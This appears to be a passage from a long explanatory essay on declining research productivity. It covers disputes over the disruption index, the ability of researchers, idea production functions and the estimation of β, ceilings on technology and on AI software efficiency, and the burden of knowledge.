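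Citation inflation is a separate objection, which removing faulty records does not address. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) report in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. A longer reference list gives later authors more chances to cite one of the references without citing the paper itself, which increases R and pushes the score towards zero. In the example above, raising R from 6 to 26 lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.15, although the paper is no less original.

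Petersen and colleagues analysed more than 7 million articles from 1995 to 2015, controlling for the length of reference lists. They found that disruptiveness rose slightly after 2005, but they consider the overall trend too small to matter. Park and colleagues reply that disruptiveness also declines when the index is calculated without R, and that randomly rearranging citations does not reproduce this decline. Petersen and colleagues think citation inflation also distorts this version of the index, though less severely.

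In *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023) disputed the decline in patents' disruptiveness. According to Petersen and colleagues, the group found many missing patent citations and, after correcting for them, rising disruption in several fields central to information technology.

*Nature* published the Belgian critique and the authors' reply together on 12 August 2026. The critique's title says that faulty data "can partially drive" the decline, which is more cautious than the title of the 2024 preprint. But VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, reports that almost all of the decline disappears once the data are corrected. Vincent Ginis, who led the work, says this does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, maintains that the decline is large and has been found in more than 100 studies. The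 Economist reports that the two sides also disagree about whether the critics correctly reconstructed the original Web of Science sample, which is not openly available.

Some decline in the index probably remains, but its size depends heavily on the data and the correction. Researchers also dispute whether the decline reflects a change in discovery at all. Larrègue and Gingras reject the index as a measure of innovation altogether in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026). According to the blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), Jens Newig and thirteen coauthors found that high scores in the social sciences usually reflect relabelled ideas, missing citations or subfields that ignore each other.

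Even an undisputed fall in average disruptiveness would not mean that breakthroughs were becoming rarer. If the number of papers grows tenfold while the share that are disruptive falls to a tenth of its earlier level, science produces as many disruptive papers as before. The average paper would be less novel, which might come from pressure to publish more.

### A larger and less selective workforce

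The share of American workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people entered first, the expansion must have lowered average ability, and the average researcher would achieve less even if discovery had become no harder. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017.

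The paper infers ability from earnings. In its model, people choose whether to attend college and then whether to become researchers, based partly on what they could earn. Surveys that follow graduates over time show that people who leave research earned less than those who stay. This suggests that researchers on the margin of the profession are less able than average, so an expansion that adds more of them lowers average ability.

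Most of the estimated decline comes from the growth of college education. Researchers have become a smaller share of college graduates, which alone would have slightly raised their average ability. But the pool of graduates grew so much, and became so much less selective, that the average still fell.

Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by graduates' wages, but this does not fully correct for a fall in graduates' average ability. If the average graduate becomes half as able and therefore earns $50,000 instead of $100,000, dividing the same budget by the lower wage gives twice as many effective researchers, although the money buys no more ability than before.

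Test scores support the idea of a less selective workforce. In a 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu compare two generations of young Americans who took the same aptitude test. Scores among future scientists and engineers were lower and more spread out in the later generation, while other workers' scores showed no such change.

Their patent evidence is weaker. Among inventors granted patents in the same year, those who had entered in the 2010s received about 43 percent fewer citations than those who had entered in the 1980s, and produced fewer breakthroughs. But later entrants had less experience, and Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that this could explain some of the gap. The gap is also compatible with the rise in breakthroughs per dollar, because comparing inventors within the same year removes any general improvement over time, and less able researchers may also cost less.

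The size of the ability effect is uncertain. The surveys that follow individuals begin only in the 1990s, so the estimate for earlier decades depends on the spread of earnings and an assumed distribution of ability. Earnings may have spread out for other reasons, such as employers starting to pay more for the same differences in skill.

The current abstract of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* reports that adjusting for researchers' ability halves the decline in research productivity found in earlier work. Average ability falls only while the research workforce is becoming less selective, so this part of the decline is temporary. Treating it as permanent makes predictions of future growth too low. In the 2024 version, correcting this error raised predicted long-run growth in income per person by half a percentage point a year.

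### How much of the fall remains?

These corrections apply to different measures and periods, so multiplying them together would be misleading. The table shows how each one changes a decline it could plausibly explain.

| Correction | Measure and period | Fall before correction | Fall after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ability halved | US productivity growth per researcher, 1960s–2000s | 8-fold | about 4-fold |
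| Patents replace growth as the count of ideas | US firms' output per research dollar, late 1970s–2010s | about 3-fold | none in patents per dollar; uncertain in percentage terms |
| Better firms gain market share more slowly | transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Missing references and citation inflation | disruptiveness of papers, 1945–2010 | large | disputed, from almost none to substantial |

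To the extent that research productivity fell because of markets or researchers' ability, the fall isn't evidence of a technological ceiling. Companies can fail to adopt good inventions no matter how many more are possible, and recruiting researchers less selectively doesn't reduce the number of possible discoveries. These explanations fit chips least well. Even if the average ability of chip researchers had halved, that would leave a ninefold fall in their research productivity, which neither weak markets nor citation errors could explain.

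## Do fishing-out models imply a finite stock of ideas?

Weak markets, faulty records and less able researchers leave part of the fall in research productivity unexplained, most clearly in computer chips. The usual explanation for the rest is fishing out, which economists express with this idea production function:

(dA/dt)/A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of technology, since dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per year. S is the effective number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall efficiency of research. The exponent λ determines how much progress increases when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling their number doubles progress if λ is 1, but has a smaller effect if λ is below 1, because they partly duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues allow for this duplication by, in effect, setting λ at three quarters.

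The last term, A^(−β), shrinks as technology advances if the diminishing-returns parameter, β, is positive. If β is 3, doubling A cuts the growth rate that a given team can achieve to one-eighth.

### Romer, Jones and Segerstrom

Paul Romer's 1990 growth model uses the simplest idea production function, with β equal to 0 and λ equal to 1, so that constant effort sustains constant percentage growth. Romer chose this form partly because it was easy to analyse. *Draft for comment* quotes him as writing that whether research opportunities are petering out "is an empirical question that this kind of theory cannot resolve".

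Charles Jones, later a coauthor of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, took up that question in 1995. The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development grew about fivefold between 1950 and 1987 without a matching rise in economic growth, so he let β be greater than zero.

Jones (2021) explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that he sometimes writes the equation for absolute gains, dA/dt, instead of percentage growth. The exponent on A is then 1 − β, which is positive if β is below 1. In that case, as with chips, earlier discoveries help each researcher add more in absolute terms.

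*Endogenous Growth without Scale Effects* (Segerstrom 1998) tries to explain why patent counts stayed roughly constant for thirty years while research employment rose sharply. Its model treats technology as a ladder. Each innovation moves a product up one rung and improves it by the same percentage, but each rung takes more research than the last. If every rung raises quality by 10 percent and requires a third more research than the one before, then after 24 rungs the product is about ten times as good, and the next rung takes almost a thousand times as much research as the first. Jones shows that the model is essentially his own equation in another form. In this example, β is about 3.

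Li (1998), in *Endogenous Growth Without Scale Effects*, a comment on Segerstrom's paper, objects that difficulty in Segerstrom's model rises with the amount of research, whether or not the research succeeds. If a team fails for ten years, the same project becomes harder. Li thinks this gets the causation backwards, because hard projects cause failures, and he makes difficulty depend only on past successes. His correction changes how quickly further improvements become harder to make, but there is still no limit to how many can be made.

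### What constant effort achieves

The equation has a simple solution if S is constant and λ is 1. Multiplying both sides by A^β gives A^(β−1) × dA/dt = θS. The left side is the rate at which A^β/β increases, so A^β rises by the same amount, βθS, every year. If A₀ is the level of technology at the start and t is the number of years since then,

A^β = A₀^β + βθSt

The right side increases without limit, so A does too. A constant team would eventually reach any level of technology, and one can calculate the year. So a positive β does not imply a finite stock of ideas.

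Progress can still become extremely slow. Suppose β is 3 and technology currently grows by 1 percent a year. With a constant number of researchers, technology doubles after about 230 years, and the next doubling takes almost 1,900 more. A tenfold improvement takes about 33,000 years.

The solution also gives the total research needed to reach a level A, which is A^β/(βθ) counting from a time when A was close to zero. Multiplying A by m therefore takes m^β times the cumulative research. If β is 3, a technology that took a million researcher-years to reach its present level would need a billion in total to become ten times as good. If β is 0.2, the value that Bloom and colleagues estimated for chips, it would need only about 1.6 million.

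Technology can grow at a constant percentage rate if research effort does too. If effort grows by n percent a year, technology eventually grows by λn/β percent. With a λ of 1 and a β of 3, research effort must grow by 3 percent a year to sustain 1 percent growth in technology. Jones argues that research effort can't keep growing indefinitely without population growth, because a country can raise the share of its people doing research only so far. He estimates that population growth accounts for only about 20 percent of US growth since 1950. The rest came from more education, better use of talent and other resources, and a rising share of people in research, none of which can increase forever. Growth could therefore slow markedly if the supply of researchers stops growing, even if technology has no limit.

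### Research as a search for a new best

The idea production function describes how difficulty rises but not why. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), the working-paper version of a model Kortum published in 1997, gives a reason. In the model, each idea is a technique drawn at random from a probability distribution, which specifies how common techniques of each quality are. In the simplest version, this distribution never changes. An idea counts as an invention only if it is better than every earlier idea for the same product.

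Suppose researchers have drawn n techniques from the same distribution, and quality varies continuously, so there are no ties. Each technique is equally likely to be the best, so the most recent one has a 1/n chance of setting a record. That chance is 1 percent for the 100th draw and 0.01 percent for the 10,000th. On average, researchers set about 5.2 records in the first 100 draws and about 4.6 in the next 9,900.

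This result holds for any continuous distribution, whether or not quality has a maximum, because whether a draw sets a record depends only on how it ranks against earlier draws. If Q is a positive measure of quality with no upper limit, Q/(1 + Q) ranks all techniques in the same order but stays below 1. Switching from Q to Q/(1 + Q) turns an unbounded distribution into a bounded one without changing which draws set records. The growing rarity of breakthroughs therefore gives no evidence about whether a maximum exists.

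Kortum uses this result to explain why patents had not kept up with research. In his model, the number of patents per year is proportional to current research divided by all past research. If research grows by 5 percent a year, the total of past research eventually grows at the same rate, so the number of patents stays constant and patents per researcher fall by 5 percent a year. This matched the record he had, which showed little trend in domestic patenting in the United States since the 1920s, or in France, Germany and Britain between 1952 and 1990, although research had expanded greatly.

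More recent American data fit the model less well. Fort and colleagues found no general fall in patents per research dollar after the late 1970s. Either companies now patent smaller inventions, or researchers no longer draw from the same distribution. Kortum allows for the second possibility, suggesting that successful research might create general knowledge that improves the distribution, but he leaves this out of the 1994 model to keep it simple.

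### What the size of improvements can reveal

The size of improvements can provide information about a maximum, but how often they occur can't. The table compares three distributions. In the uniform distribution, every quality between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The exponential distribution has no maximum, but high values quickly become rare. High values are much more common in the Pareto distribution, which economists often use to describe large fortunes. With an exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1, the chance that a draw exceeds x is 1/x².

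| Distribution of quality | Maximum | Expected best of 100 draws | Expected best of 10,000 draws | Average improvement if the 100th draw is a record | Average improvement if the 10,000th draw is a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.9999 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Exponential with mean 1 | none | 5.2 | 9.8 | 25% | 11% |
| Pareto with exponent 2 | none | 18 | 177 | 100% | 100% |

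Records become rarer at the same rate under the uniform, exponential and Pareto distributions. But a hundredfold increase in research improves the best technique by only 1 percent under the uniform distribution, while it nearly doubles it under the exponential and makes it ten times as good under the Pareto.

The figures for the exponential distribution, 5.2 and 9.8, equal the expected numbers of records because each record beats the previous best by 1 on average, however good that was. Kortum points out that only the exponential distribution has this property. He also shows that only a Pareto distribution makes the average percentage improvement independent of the previous best.

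Kortum therefore needs a Pareto distribution to explain why productivity kept growing exponentially while the number of patents per year stayed constant. If the same number of inventions each year produces the same percentage growth, the average invention must keep raising productivity by the same percentage. Under the uniform distribution, inventions would have arrived just as often, but productivity would soon have almost stopped rising.

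*Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on Kortum's work, derives growth in this search model by multiplying the chance of finding a new best technique by the average improvement it brings. If k is the Pareto exponent, the chance that a draw beats the present technology is proportional to A^(−k), and the average percentage improvement is constant. The growth rate is therefore proportional to the number of researchers times A^(−k), which is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = k. A high β means that very good techniques are rare, but better ones still exist however good the present technology is.

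Shrinking improvements do not prove that a maximum exists. If quality follows a normal distribution, it has no upper limit, but improvements still shrink as quality rises. Draws more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean exceed that threshold by about 0.32 standard deviations on average, while draws above 3.85 exceed theirs by only 0.23. Under an exponential distribution, improvements are constant in absolute terms but shrink as a percentage.

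Steady improvements cannot rule out a distant limit either. Suppose the quality of techniques follows the Pareto distribution in the table but cannot exceed 1,000. Without this limit, only one draw in a million would exceed 1,000, so the limit has about a 1 percent chance of affecting any of the first 10,000 draws. Researchers could improve their technology more than a hundredfold without seeing any sign of the limit.

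### Why the fishing metaphor misleads

The term "fishing out" suggests a closed pond, where catches shrink as the fish are removed and stop when none are left. The idea production function has no variable for the number of ideas remaining. To represent a finite stock, it would need a term for the distance to a ceiling, so that growth fell to zero there.

Kortum's researchers are more like people fishing in an open sea who keep a fish only if it is larger than any they have caught before. The larger their record catch, the longer it takes to beat, even though they have not noticeably depleted the sea.

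New technologies can also replenish the stock of ideas, as electric power did after steam. *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (2025) builds this into a growth model in which every line of products eventually stagnates but research keeps creating new lines, so the economy can go on growing.

Progress may also improve the ideas researchers can find. *Innovation as a search process* considers the case in which the worst technique researchers might draw improves in step with the best one they have. A new draw then always has the same chance of beating the current best, and a constant number of researchers sustains constant growth, as in Romer's model. Existing inventions can also add to the supply of ideas, because new ideas are often combinations of old ones, as Jones notes in the abstract of *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023).

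A measured β therefore combines depletion and restocking. A high value means depletion has far outpaced restocking, but it doesn't show that restocking must end.

### How well can anyone measure β?

Published estimates of β usually depend on an assumed value of λ, because data from a steadily growing economy can only be used to estimate the ratio of the two. Between 1948 and 2014, US TFP grew by an average of 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent. If technology grows by λn/β percent when effort grows by n percent, then λ/β is 1.41/5.15, or about 0.27. These averages fit a λ of 1 with a β of 3.7, and also a λ of 0.25 with a β of 0.9.

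These pairs imply the same past, but their predictions of what would happen if research effort stopped growing differ enormously. The table shows how long further progress would then take, starting from growth of 1.41 percent a year.

| λ | β | Years to double TFP | Years to raise TFP tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 225 | 87,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 99 | 2,600 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 69 | 560 |

Small departures from steady growth could in principle separate the two parameters. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried this with Bloom and colleagues' data for the US economy. Technology and research effort rose together so closely (correlation 0.974) that the 67 years of data contain only about as much information for this purpose as three independent observations. Their best estimates are 5.4 for β (standard error 2.5) and 1.3 for λ (standard error 0.8). The ratio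 λ/β is more certain, at about 0.25 (standard error 0.06), provided that λ is positive.

Even that condition is statistically uncertain. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect on growth. If λ were zero, chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to research about 13 percent of the time. They conclude that anyone who believes that more researchers drove US productivity growth must have other reasons for thinking so. Such reasons are easy to find, since nobody thinks that chips would have improved without engineers, but the national data add little to them.

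Studies suggest that λ may be well below 1. Erdil and colleagues cite reviews in which Neves and Sequeira combined many published estimates and found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers, but only weak diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas. If these findings are right, estimates of β that assume a λ of 1 are too high, because they include the effect of duplicated work as well as fishing out.

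*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of the exponent on research effort that range from 0.10 to 0.85. The estimates of the exponent on the stock of knowledge, which corresponds to 1 − β, range from 0.02 to 1.44. These imply a β between about −0.4 and 1, far below the estimate of about 3 for the US economy. Part of the gap arises because many of the studies measure ideas by patents instead of TFP.

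In Kortum's model, a 1 percent increase in all past research raises productivity by 1/β percent. The estimate of β also depends on the share of productivity growth credited to research. Statistical studies generally put the effect of a 1 percent increase below 0.1 percent, which would make β greater than 10. But with an effect that small, industrial research accounts for only 10 to 20 percent of productivity growth. Crediting all of the growth to research gives estimates of β near 3.

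Research effort is also hard to measure. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light but left it out because they could not count the relevant research. Electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all lowered the price, and the research behind them took place in different industries. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, found that laboratory equipment and computers are essential to American research and that more researchers cannot easily make up for a lack of them. If an equation includes only researchers, a shortage of equipment can therefore look like a shortage of ideas.

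TFP is no easier to measure. For China, Erdil and colleagues report one estimate of 3.6 percent annual growth from 1978 to 2004 and another of about zero. The estimates differ mainly because they use different figures for national output. Alston and Pardey (2022) object in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* that Bloom and colleagues' conclusion rests on a specific conception of ideas, in which economic growth is proportional to the number of researchers.

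Better data can separate β from λ. Erdil and colleagues also studied Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared computer network. They measured effort as tests per day and progress as the reduction in computation the program needed to play equally well. With 255 observations and a weaker correlation between effort and progress, they estimated a β of 0.48 and a λ of 0.39, both with standard errors below 0.1. Dividing the two growth rates, as many studies do, would have made λ/β almost three times too high. One weakness of the result is that developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case progress would partly cause the effort.

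Klüppel and Knott, in *Are ideas being fished out?*, tested fishing out directly with data on US firms. They found that firms produce more new knowledge when the existing stock of knowledge is larger, and concluded that fishing out appears unable to explain the decline in research productivity. Their result counts against a β above 1, at which absolute gains shrink as knowledge grows, but is compatible with a β between 0 and 1, at which gains grow more slowly than the stock. They also found that research productivity fell from year to year even after they accounted for knowledge and research labour. This remaining decline must come from something that affects all firms. One candidate is the depletion of ideas that every firm draws on, unless their measure of knowledge already captures it.

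## How does growth behave when technology has an upper bound?

The idea production function lets technology improve forever, but the economist Robin Hanson argues that this cannot happen in a universe like ours. Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* quotes his book *The Age of Em*, where he writes that the economy would grow by a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰ if the growth rates of the last century continued for another million years. He thinks such growth is physically impossible, at least if it means more value for minds like ours.

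Hanson does not state the growth rate in this passage. Growth by a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years requires only 0.69 percent a year, while 2 percent would give a factor of about 10⁸⁶⁰⁰. The argument holds at either rate. At 2 percent a year, the economy would grow by a factor of 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, in about 9,300 years.

The arithmetic counts against endless exponential growth, but not against endless growth that keeps slowing. Suppose β is 3, the number of researchers stays constant and technology now improves by 1 percent a year. Under the unbounded equation, technology after a million years would be only about 31 times as good as today, which is plausible.

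Hanson needs further premises to conclude that there is a ceiling. He argues that physical resources can hardly grow once people have turned all available matter into advanced artifacts. The space of possible designs is effectively infinite, but useful improvements would become astronomically rare. Virtual worlds could become more detailed without limit, but creatures similar to humans would gain only limited value from the extra detail.

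Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, objected to an earlier version of this argument in a post for Econlib (2010). He asked whether people would also run out of interesting art within a million years. If art is open-ended, useful technology may be too, because people could keep finding new applications even if science were complete.

Hanson replied that he expects discoveries to continue, but that each new one will have close substitutes among billions of earlier ones and so add almost nothing to anyone's life. Discoveries can continue forever even if their total value has a ceiling. For example, if the first discovery adds 1 unit of value and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 2.

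Caplan's comparison with art does not refute Hanson, but it shows how much the ceiling depends on psychology. Hanson concedes that some possible creatures might gain ever more value from ever rarer discoveries, but argues that humans are not like that and that competition is unlikely to produce such creatures. He also expects the economy to keep growing slowly as it spreads through space. Even if it spread at the speed of light, after a million years the volume within reach would be growing by only 0.0003 percent a year.

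### Adding a ceiling to the equation

The simplest way to add a ceiling, Ā, is to multiply the idea production function by one more factor:

(dA/dt)/A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β) × (1 − A/Ā)

The new factor is close to 1 when technology is far below the ceiling, and falls to zero at the ceiling.

If β is 0 and the number of researchers is constant, technology follows an S-shaped curve. If it would grow by 2 percent a year without a ceiling, it takes about 230 years to rise from 1 percent of the ceiling to 50 percent, a fiftyfold improvement. Over the next 230 years, it rises from 50 percent to 99 percent, which is not quite a doubling. With a λ of 1, having twice as many researchers would shorten each stage to 115 years without raising the ceiling.

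The ceiling also changes the β that economists would measure. Let x be A/Ā, the present level of technology as a share of the ceiling. When A rises by 1 percent, the new factor, 1 − x, falls by x/(1 − x) percent. At x = 0.5, for example, x rises to 0.505 and 1 − x falls from 0.5 to 0.495, which is a fall of 1 percent. This adds to the fall that β already causes, so

measured β = β + x/(1 − x)

Other formulas for the ceiling give different results. *GATE* defines growth potential as the remaining distance to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, as a share of the distance at the start. If a technology begins at one ten-thousandth of its ceiling, its growth potential has halved by the time it reaches one hundredth, because it has covered two of the four factors of ten. With this formula, the extra term in the measured β is 1/ln(1/x), where ln is the natural logarithm.

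| Technology as a share of its ceiling (x) | Addition to β with the factor 1 − x | Addition to β with the logarithmic factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9.5 |

With the factor 1 − x, a ceiling is very hard to detect when technology is still far below it. If technology could still improve tenfold, measured β would be only 0.11 higher than without a ceiling. The standard error of Erdil and colleagues' estimate for the US economy was 2.5, more than twenty times that difference.

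A single measurement of β can't locate the ceiling either. A measured β of 3 could mean that the underlying β is 3 and any ceiling is far away, or that the underlying β is 0 and technology is already at three quarters of its ceiling. If technology improves by another 10 percent, the measured β stays at 3 in the first case but rises to 4.7 in the second. A ceiling therefore makes the measured β rise over time. With the logarithmic factor, the rise begins much earlier, so a small increase would not mean that the ceiling is close.

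### When every invention has a limit

An economy can also grow without limit even if each of its technologies has a limit. *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing* (Young, 1993) models this for efficiency gains from production experience. In earlier models, experience could raise productivity forever. Young objected that technology should then have improved fairly steadily throughout history, since people have always produced goods. But for millennia, Europeans used a harness that strangled their horses, until the Avars introduced a better one in the sixth century.

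He argued that diminishing returns alone would not explain such long stagnation, because a growing population accumulates experience faster and can offset them. China's population grew enormously in the 600 years after the Sung dynasty, yet by his account its technology barely advanced.

In Young's model, goods form an endless line in order of sophistication. Experience reduces the labour needed to make each good down to a minimum, where learning stops. More sophisticated goods have a lower minimum, but they start out worse than mature ones. The steam engine, for instance, was mainly a pump for mines even after James Watt improved it in 1765, and water still supplied 48 percent of the primary power in American manufacturing in 1869.

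When technology has an upper bound, growth needs both invention and experience. If invention is cheap, it outpaces experience, and subsidies for invention do not raise long-run growth. If invention is too expensive or markets are too small, nobody invents, and growth stops once people have learned all they can about existing goods. A large enough market would restart growth, even though the economy would seem to have reached a technological ceiling.

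Zeira (2002), in *Innovations, Patent Races and Endogenous Growth*, assumes that only a limited number of innovations are available at any one time. The inventors of the car, for example, could not have invented the air bag next, because the need for one became clear only after years of experience with traffic. In the model, each industry has one possible innovation per period, which raises productivity by a fixed percentage. If a period lasts a decade and each innovation raises productivity by 20 percent, productivity can't grow faster than 1.8 percent a year, however many researchers there are. This limits the rate of growth but not the level of technology, which at that maximum rate would be about 9,000 times as high after 500 years and still rising.

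Additional researchers join a race for the same patent, and they help somewhat if there are several ways to search. Suppose the best method has a 50 percent chance of success, the next 25 percent and the third 12.5 percent. Three teams using different methods then have a combined 87.5 percent chance, and a fourth could add only about 6 points. Zeira finds that most teams would choose the most promising methods, so they would duplicate much of each other's work.

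In this model, growth can stay steady while research effort rises greatly, even if there is no ceiling and ideas do not become harder to find. Research productivity falls because there are more researchers, not because technology is more advanced, so it would recover if their number fell. The model fits computer chips better than corn, because a fixed supply of innovations cannot explain why growth in corn yields slowed while research on corn expanded.

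### Can new products keep growth going?

In *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, Aghion, Bergeaud, Boppart and Brouillette assume that research can improve an existing product only so far. Each firm improves one product until, at a random moment, it runs out of ideas. The quality of the firm's product then stays the same while the average product improves, and the firm's product leaves the market once it has fallen far enough behind. Meanwhile, new firms introduce products that still have room for improvement, as digital cameras did when film cameras had little left.

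When the model's parameters are set to match American data, including growth of 2 percent a year, a product has about four years, on average, before its firm runs out of ideas. Only about 40 percent of products are still improving at any time, by roughly 4.4 percent a year, but this is enough to keep average quality rising. If population growth fell from 1 percent to zero, economic growth would fall only to 1.78 percent, even though every product has a limit. In Jones's model, which puts no limit on technology, the same fall in population growth would eventually reduce economic growth towards zero.

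This result depends on the quality at which new products start. In the model, they always start at the same fraction of the current average quality, 87 percent with these parameters, so they incorporate most of the progress made on earlier products. Aghion and his coauthors acknowledge that growth in average quality would stall without this assumption. Growth would then come only from a wider variety of products, which in their model requires a growing population.

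Whether quality has a ceiling can depend on where new product lines start. Suppose every line can improve tenfold and then stops. If each new line starts where the last one ended, quality reaches 10, 100, 1,000 and so on without limit. If each line starts at 1, quality never exceeds 10. Finally, suppose new lines inherit only part of earlier progress and start at the square root of the last line's final quality. Quality then reaches 10, 32, 56, 75 and so on, but never exceeds 100. In this case the economy has a ceiling even though people can keep creating new product lines forever.

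Some evidence suggests that new products build on earlier progress. Aghion and his coauthors cite a study by Jensen, McGuckin and Stiroh, which found that newer American manufacturing plants were more productive than earlier ones. They also cite an estimate that about three quarters of US productivity growth between 2003 and 2013 came from firms improving their existing products. In their model, such improvements would contribute nothing to long-run growth if new products always started at the same quality. This is good evidence that the starting quality isn't fixed. But it can't establish that new products inherit all earlier progress, because quality also rises for a long time when they inherit only part of it.

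The model also assumes that discovering a better kind of product always takes the same amount of labour, however advanced the existing ones are. New products can therefore keep replacing those that can no longer be improved. Young similarly assumes that the line of goods never ends and that the labour needed to invent the next one does not rise. Both models show that limits on individual technologies need not stop growth, but they assume an unlimited supply of better technologies.

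### Limits on AI software

Models in which AI systems improve AI software need an upper bound because their equations can otherwise make software infinitely good within a finite time. This happens if returns are high enough, since better software adds to research effort, which improves the software again.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models progress after AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. Davidson and Houlden measure the returns to research by r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the one before. Their median estimate of r at the start is 1.2. They assume that r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling.

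At the median, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings and progress slows from then on, so in this model a ceiling slows progress while it is still distant. Davidson and Houlden warn that their assumption about how returns decline could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the ceiling or hold up until software is within a factor of ten of it.

They estimate that software could become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times as efficient, using human learning as a reference point. A human brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years of learning. They assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸, which is 10,000 times as many, and widen this gap to between 10² and 10⁶ to allow for uncertainty. They then consider how much more efficient than human learning an AI system's training could become:

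| Possible advantage over human learning | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Enough data for a network as large as the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
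| Better coordination than language allows | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low estimates together gives a gain of about 10⁴, and multiplying the high ones gives about 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10¹⁰ because they may have counted some gains twice, and they describe much of the exercise as guesswork. The largest entry depends on a rule that a language model should train on about 20 pieces of text for each adjustable parameter. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, so by this rule it has far too little data. Davidson and Houlden note that the best ratio for a brain could be completely different.

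*GATE* puts the ceiling much lower. Its default is 10,000 times the software efficiency of 2025 in one place and 100,000 times in another, within a range from 50 times to 100 million times. It bases these figures on three rough arguments. A theoretical minimum for the size of an image-recognition network suggests that training could become about 10¹⁰ times as efficient. A comparison between the brain and one estimate of the computation needed for human-level AI suggests 10¹². The third argument is that efficiency has improved about 10,000-fold since 2014, and another 10,000-fold improvement seems more likely than not. The default is close to this third and most cautious figure, while the other two are above the top of the range. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the model, says that the model's results depend on such assumptions and are not forecasts.

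Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates a gain of about 10¹², but this adds little independent support because it reuses Davidson and Houlden's figures for progress beyond human learning. The paper's estimate for chips has a firmer basis, since the minimum energy for erasing a bit leaves room for chips to become roughly a million times as energy-efficient. But that limit applies only to computation that erases information, so reversible computing might avoid it.

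The software ceiling strongly affects predictions of how far AI could advance without more computing power. Davidson and Houlden give about a 20 percent chance that software improvements alone will compress at least ten years of AI progress at recent rates into one year. They equate a year of progress with a tenfold gain in efficiency, so ten years of progress would require a ceiling at least 10¹⁰ times above the starting point. If the ceiling were only 10,000 times higher, as in *GATE*'s lower default, software improvements could produce about four years of progress, no matter how fast the research went.

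## How much does the growing burden of knowledge slow researchers?

The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who developed the growth models with fishing out) set out the burden-of-knowledge hypothesis in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009). The hypothesis is that innovation gets harder as knowledge accumulates, because researchers have to learn what earlier generations found before they can add to it.

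Benjamin Jones (2010) reports in *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?* that journals published 941,000 articles in 2006 and that the annual number was doubling every 13 years. Research productivity in the US economy also halves about every 13 years, but this match is not evidence that the burden of knowledge slows researchers. If the number of researchers grows and economic growth stays the same, there will be more papers and less economic growth per researcher, however much each of them has to learn. Article counts also exaggerate the burden, since researchers can work at the frontier of a field without reading most articles.

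### Choosing how long to train

Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, treats the length of training as a choice. He assumes that innovators want to contribute as much as possible over their lives and do no research while they train. Let E be the number of years spent in training, f(E) the effect of that training on later output, and g(E) a person's natural ability at that point. If G(E) is the total ability left in all the remaining years, lifetime output is f(E) × G(E). Another year of training makes every later year more productive but costs a year of research. The best choice is the point where the gain equals the loss:

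f′(E) × G(E) = f(E) × g(E)

Here f′(E) is the gain from one more year of training.

Suppose a researcher has 40 years to divide between training and research, with equal ability throughout. The first 5 years of training cover the basics and are useless on their own. After that, each doubling of advanced training raises annual output by 19 percent. Lifetime output is then highest with 12 years of training and 28 of research. If the basics grow to 10 years, the best split becomes 16 years of training and 24 of research, and lifetime output falls by about 18 percent. Training lengthens by 4 years rather than 5 because the researcher cuts advanced training from 7 years to 6 to leave more time for research.

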